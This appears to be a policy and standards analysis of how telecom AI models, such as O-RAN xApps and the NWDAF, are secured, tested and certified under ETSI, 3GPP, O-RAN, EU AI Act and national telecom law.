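The standard assigns duties by role. The vendor of the traffic-steering xApp is a "developer" and the network operator is a "system operator". An operator that fine-tunes the model becomes a developer too, because the definition includes anyone who adapts a model. The operator is also a "data custodian" for its own measurements.

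Several of the provisions that matter most for the six premises are only recommendations:

| Premise | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin | Publish hashes of model components supplied to others | Document the sources of training data and share this with operators |
| 2. Sound data | Check and clean data, and repeat this when revising a model after user feedback or continuous learning | Record the source and date of public data |
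| 3. Tests | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent security testers, and test a major update like a new model |
| 4. Authorised changes | Track, authenticate and version-control assets | Log changes to prompts and configuration |
| 5. Running copy | No specific provision | Monitor internal states where this helps security |
| 6. Live conditions | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for drift or poisoning, and monitor performance |

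The standard requires developers to document the source of public training data, because someone may have poisoned it, but only recommends doing so for other training data. Telecom models learn mostly from private network measurements, and phones can send false measurements, so this distinction suits them less well than it suits a language model trained on web pages.

The operator must keep logs but is only advised to analyse them, so it could still conform if it recorded every forecast the steering xApp makes but never compared any of them with the actual load.

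The standard recommends repeating security tests after "major" updates but does not define "major". A vendor could therefore classify each weekly retraining as minor and continue without repeating the tests, although a year of small changes may produce a very different model.

Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee behind the standard, said it allows organisations to have "full confidence" in AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. However, the standard states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after controls are in place.

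National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline did not apply to operators. The entry in Estonia's national catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. An operator that wants its vendors to follow the standard should therefore require this in their contracts.

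Checking conformity is harder. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against the standard. In January 2026, however, the trade association techUK described that document as still in development in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without an agreed evaluation method, two vendors can both claim conformity after doing very different amounts of work. An operator should therefore ask a vendor for evidence that it meets each provision, not just a statement of compliance.

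### How a network product gets certified

A *Security Assurance Specification* (SCAS) is a set of security requirements and test cases for one class of network product. 3GPP publishes separate SCASs for many core functions, for management functions and for virtualised products. The GSMA, an association of mobile operators, uses them in its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025) brought the scheme's framework to version 3.0 in February 2025.

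NESAS has two parts. Auditors examine how the vendor develops and maintains its products, and a laboratory tests a particular product against the SCAS for its class. Operators can then use the results when choosing equipment, without repeating every test.

Certification works only if two laboratories testing the same product reach the same verdict. GSMA's *NESAS Security Assurance Specification Development Requirements* (2023) therefore calls for requirements that a laboratory can test in practice and that produce unambiguous results. Encryption on a network link meets these criteria well, since a tester can capture the messages and check whether they are readable. A learned model's behaviour meets them less well, because the result depends on which inputs the tester tries.

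Retraining also limits what a product certificate can cover. The laboratory tests one version of a product, but an NWDAF may train a new model on the operator's own data the week after installation. The laboratory cannot test that model in advance, though it could test the controls around it, for example by altering a model file and checking that the NWDAF does not load it.

### What the NWDAF tests examine

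TS 33.521 is the SCAS for the core network's analytics function, the NWDAF. ETSI published it in Europe as *5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024). It contains one test written specifically for the NWDAF and one adapted to it.

The special test concerns privacy. An NWDAF combines data from many sources, so its results could reveal more about a subscriber than the person reading them is entitled to know. The tester creates an account by following the vendor's instructions, uses it to retrieve analytics results, and checks that this does not reveal the subscriber's permanent identifier.

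The adapted test checks whether the NWDAF's interface can withstand malformed messages. It covers three protocols, TCP, HTTP/2 and JSON.

Neither test examines a model. Suppose an intruder replaced an NWDAF's load-prediction model with one that always predicts 10%. The NWDAF would still pass both tests, because its answers would contain no subscriber identifiers and its interface would still handle bad messages properly. TS 33.521 also refers to sections of 3GPP's general catalogue of security tests, which cover topics such as stored data, web servers and vulnerability scanning, but it adds nothing about models to them.

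Even the privacy test proved difficult to write clearly. After the GSMA's NESAS group gave feedback on TS 33.521, Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon drafted a revision in November 2025, which describes the existing test as incomplete or unclear. Under the revised test in 3GPP's *Corrections to 33.521 based on GSMA NESASG feedbacks* (2025):

1. The tester makes another function handle private information, for example by having a phone register with the network.
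2. A simulated consumer asks the NWDAF for analytics that would draw on that information.
3. The tester inspects the reply.
4. The NWDAF passes if the reply contains neither the subscriber's permanent identifier nor anything else on an agreed list of private data.

This is an improvement, because the old test could pass a product that revealed a phone's location as long as it hid the identifier. But the draft adds no test of the model, its file or its accuracy.

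3GPP could add a model integrity test without first changing its security architecture. An NWDAF requirement in a SCAS can come either from another specification or from a threat that 3GPP has listed for that product, as the privacy test did. 3GPP could list model replacement as a threat and write a test in which the AnLF receives a model file with one altered bit and passes only if it rejects the file, which would give a result as clear as that of an encryption test.

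### O-RAN's list of AI requirements

O-RAN has gone further on paper. In February 2026 the O-RAN Alliance summarised version 14.0 of its security requirements in a table of mandatory items. Under "AI/ML Security" the table lists 14 of them, which differ greatly in how easily a laboratory could test them:

| Item | What a tester could do |
|---|---|
| Model integrity, confidentiality, authentication and authorisation | Alter a model file, or request one without permission |
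| AI authentication and authorisation | Send requests with missing or invalid credentials |
| Secure data sourcing, sanitisation and transformation | Review records, and feed in known bad data |
| Data poisoning prevention | Plant poisoned records of a known kind |
| Adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs) | Review the training records |
| Differential privacy (limiting any one person's effect on the model) | Review the training program and its settings |
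| Model splitting | Inspect the design |
| Feature selection training (choosing which inputs to use) | Inspect the design and training records |
| Model distillation (training one model to imitate another) | Inspect the training records |
| Model agility via retraining | Ask the product to retrain and release a model |
| Model ensemble methods (combining several models) | Inspect the design |
| Explainable models | Request explanations, then judge them by some agreed standard |
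| Energy and latency obfuscation (hiding clues in power use and timing) | Measure both and try to infer something about the model |
| Robust AI/ML models | Nothing until someone defines "robust" |

The first two items describe controls that either work or do not, but many of the others are techniques that a vendor can use without achieving the intended result. For example, a vendor might train a model on one kind of misleading input and leave it vulnerable to another. Not every technique suits every model. Splitting a load forecaster across processors may gain nothing if it fits easily on one.

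Differential privacy shows how much can depend on a single setting. Let M be the training program, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one subscriber's records, and let S be any set of possible models. The program is ε-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, one subscriber can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely, which also limits how much one hostile phone can affect the model. With ε = 20, the factor is about 485 million, which gives no useful protection, but the program still satisfies the definition of differential privacy. The limit also weakens when attackers cooperate, because the factor for k subscribers is e^(kε). A hundred phones at ε = 0.1 could make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely. A requirement for differential privacy therefore guarantees little unless it sets a maximum ε.

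"Robust AI/ML models" can become a testable requirement too, but someone has to make several choices first. In the format of a SCAS test, a requirement for the steering xApp might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the test case | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Verify that small measurement errors do not change the chosen cell |
| Starting conditions | The approved model file, and 10,000 recorded network states in which one cell's signal is at least 6 dB stronger than any other's |
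| Steps | For each state, run a named search program for ten seconds to find a change of up to 1 dB per signal reading that alters the choice |
| Expected result | The program succeeds in no more than 10 states |
| Evidence | The model's hash, the program's log and every input that altered the choice |

The test would take about 28 hours on one machine and give a clear pass or fail. It would not cover larger errors, false load figures or a stronger search program, and retraining the model would make the result out of date. These limits are acceptable if the certificate lists them, but simply labelling the model "robust" would mislead operators.

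The February summary gives a short list, and the specification it summarises contains the detailed requirements. Before relying on an item in the list, an operator should check whether the specification supplies the missing thresholds.

The O-RAN Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) announced version 15.00 in July. The summary of this version mentions stronger requirements for preventing unauthorised software installation and for handling failed updates and rollbacks, which help protect a model that ships inside an application package. It mentions no change to the AI items. Most of the additions to the accompanying test specification concern encryption, certificates and the link to the radio unit.

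Contracts should specify which O-RAN version applies. ETSI also publishes these documents, but its *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1, and its *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 7.0, which is six major versions behind O-RAN's own version 13. A contract that cites only the ETSI number could commit the vendor to much older requirements.

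### O-RAN starts certifying security

The O-RAN Alliance published its first SCAS and a security certificate, both for the radio unit, in the same July 2026 batch. The SCAS specifies which requirements apply to the unit and which test cases to use. The Alliance designed it so that other schemes can adopt it, including NESAS and the version run by Germany's cybersecurity agency.

The next security assurance specification (SCAS) will cover the distributed unit. The O-RAN Alliance's *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026) gives its expected publication date as October 2026, after intellectual property reviews and board approval. The alliance's plans for 2026 also include a SCAS for the service management and orchestration (SMO) framework.

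The SMO document will probably matter most for machine learning models, because the SMO validates application packages and often trains the models. The 2026 plans omit the near-real-time RIC, so the steering and slicing xApps could keep running on a platform with no O-RAN security certificate, even after the radio equipment on either side of it has one.

### When the EU AI Act applies to a network model

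The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Public telecom networks are part of that infrastructure, so the difficult question is usually whether a model is a safety component.

The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Its recital on critical infrastructure is narrower. It describes components that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the system does not need in order to function. It gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Applied to a telecom network, the text as adopted in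 2024 suggests the following:

| Model | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects overheating batteries at a mobile site | Probably | It protects people and property, and the network can run without it |
| Steers traffic between cells | Probably not | Its purpose is performance |
| Puts cells to sleep at night | Unclear | Its purpose is saving energy, but an error could block emergency calls |
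| Detects intruders and nothing else | No | The recital excludes it |

Most of the models in earlier sections may therefore fall outside the high-risk category, although their failures could affect many more people than a faulty battery monitor would. The sleeping-cell model is the hardest case. An operator could argue that neighbouring cells can carry emergency calls, but it would need to show this for each site, especially in rural areas where cells overlap little.

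If a model is high-risk, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the model's accuracy level and how it was measured. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. If the model keeps learning in service, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. Security measures must address, where appropriate, poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

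Article 15 touches on several of the six premises but sets no numbers. What counts as "appropriate" will depend on standards and on how regulators interpret them. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* describes an ETSI study, TR 104 065, that compares the standards the Act needs with ETSI's work plan to find what is missing.

For safety components of critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, and the Act does not require an outside body to examine the model. The assessment therefore resembles a vendor's claim to meet EN 304 223, except that a regulator can demand the documents and impose fines.

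The Act accommodates retraining more easily than a product certificate does. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles approving the procedure that produces a model instead of each set of weights. An operator that makes unplanned changes may become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

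None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Vendors could still start collecting the evidence now, since they can't reconstruct the origin of training data years after discarding the records.

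### Telecom security law

General telecom security law already applies, whether or not a fault involves AI. The EU's NIS2 Directive (2022) requires network operators to manage security risks, including those from suppliers. If a significant incident occurs, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An incident can be any event that compromises a service's availability, so a large outage caused by a faulty model could qualify even without an attacker.

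The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 counts anything that compromises a network's performance or functionality as a security compromise. Operators must take steps to prevent such compromises and must report significant ones to the regulator, Ofcom, which can fine them up to 10% of relevant turnover. The UK's separate code of practice on AI cybersecurity is voluntary, and TechUK expected the government to update it to match EN 304 223.

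Both laws make an operator answerable for the network's security, but neither requires a hash of the weights or a test for backdoors. An operator that ignored known risks in its models could still find it hard to defend that choice after an outage.

India imposes narrower duties, according to Agarwal and Nene (2026). Their paper, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, found that the country's telecom law, cybersecurity rules and data protection law all concentrate on security incidents and data breaches. These rules may not cover a model that gradually gives worse service or serves some districts badly.

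In an O-RAN network, for example, engineers might collect data for a beamforming model mainly from users along one diagonal path across a square area, then test the model on more data from the same path. The model will score well but may still serve the rest of the square poorly. No one has attacked the network or leaked any data, so the operator has nothing to report under rules about breaches.

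Agarwal and Nene propose a category of "telecommunications AI incident" that covers disruption, degradation or manipulation of service, misuse of network resources, and harm to people or the environment. They want India to require reports of serious AI failures and to put an existing government body in charge of collecting them. Agarwal works for India's telecom department, but the paper presents the proposals as personal views.

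A reporting duty would help operators learn from one another's failures, which they have commercial reasons to hide. But it would not expose the diagonal-path fault, because an operator can't report a fault that its tests have missed. The duty would also need a threshold, because forecasts constantly get worse as traffic changes. If every drop in accuracy counted as "degradation", the regulator would receive thousands of reports of minor problems. Lost service, measured in subscriber-hours, would be a more useful trigger, with a separate one for lasting differences between districts.

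India also has voluntary standards, including one for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems that its Telecommunication Engineering Centre published in 2023. A fairness assessment could catch the diagonal-path fault before deployment if the assessors compared service across the whole area.

### Advisory and industry work

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission takes advice from an industry council called CSRIC, whose 2024–2026 term included work on AI and machine learning in communications networks. The council's recommendations do not bind operators unless the commission turns them into rules.

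The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is also preparing a global recommendation, X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems. In June 2026 one of its study groups "determined" the recommendation (ITU, 2026), which is a step before final approval. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

TM Forum, an industry association, rates how far a network runs itself, from level 0 (manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). The scale measures automation, so a high level is not evidence of model integrity. A network that acts on a bad model's decisions without human review could score higher than one where staff catch the mistakes.

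### Coverage of the six premises

The table below compares these documents with the assurance argument. It also includes three that earlier sections covered: TS 104 033 on computing platforms, TS 28.105 on model management, and Annex X of TS 33.501 on access to models. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and only from December 2027.

| Premise | Documents that address it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
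| 1. The stated party made the model from the stated data | O-RAN package signatures; hashes under EN 304 223; the optional Model BoM in TS 104 033 | No required proof that the vendor used the data it names |
| 2. The data were sound | Data checks in EN 304 223; O-RAN's item on poisoning; Article 15 | No agreed test for poisoned data |
| 3. Tests show that the model meets its requirement | Test reports under TS 28.105; testing duties in EN 304 223; Article 15 | No common pass marks, and no NWDAF-specific certification test of a model |
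| 4. Only authorised parties have changed it | Annex X of TS 33.501; O-RAN's access controls; version control under EN 304 223 | No required approval of each retrained model in the core |
| 5. The running copy is the approved one | O-RAN's item on model integrity; the recommended check before inference in TS 104 033 | No standard procedure for attesting the weights of a running xApp |
| 6. Conditions match the tests and inputs are truthful | Recommended monitoring in EN 304 223; accuracy monitoring in the NWDAF; Article 15 | No required comparison with independent measurements |
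| If a premise fails | Recovery plans under EN 304 223; fail-safe plans under Article 15; incident reporting under NIS2 and UK law | No standard test of whether a fallback can take over in time |
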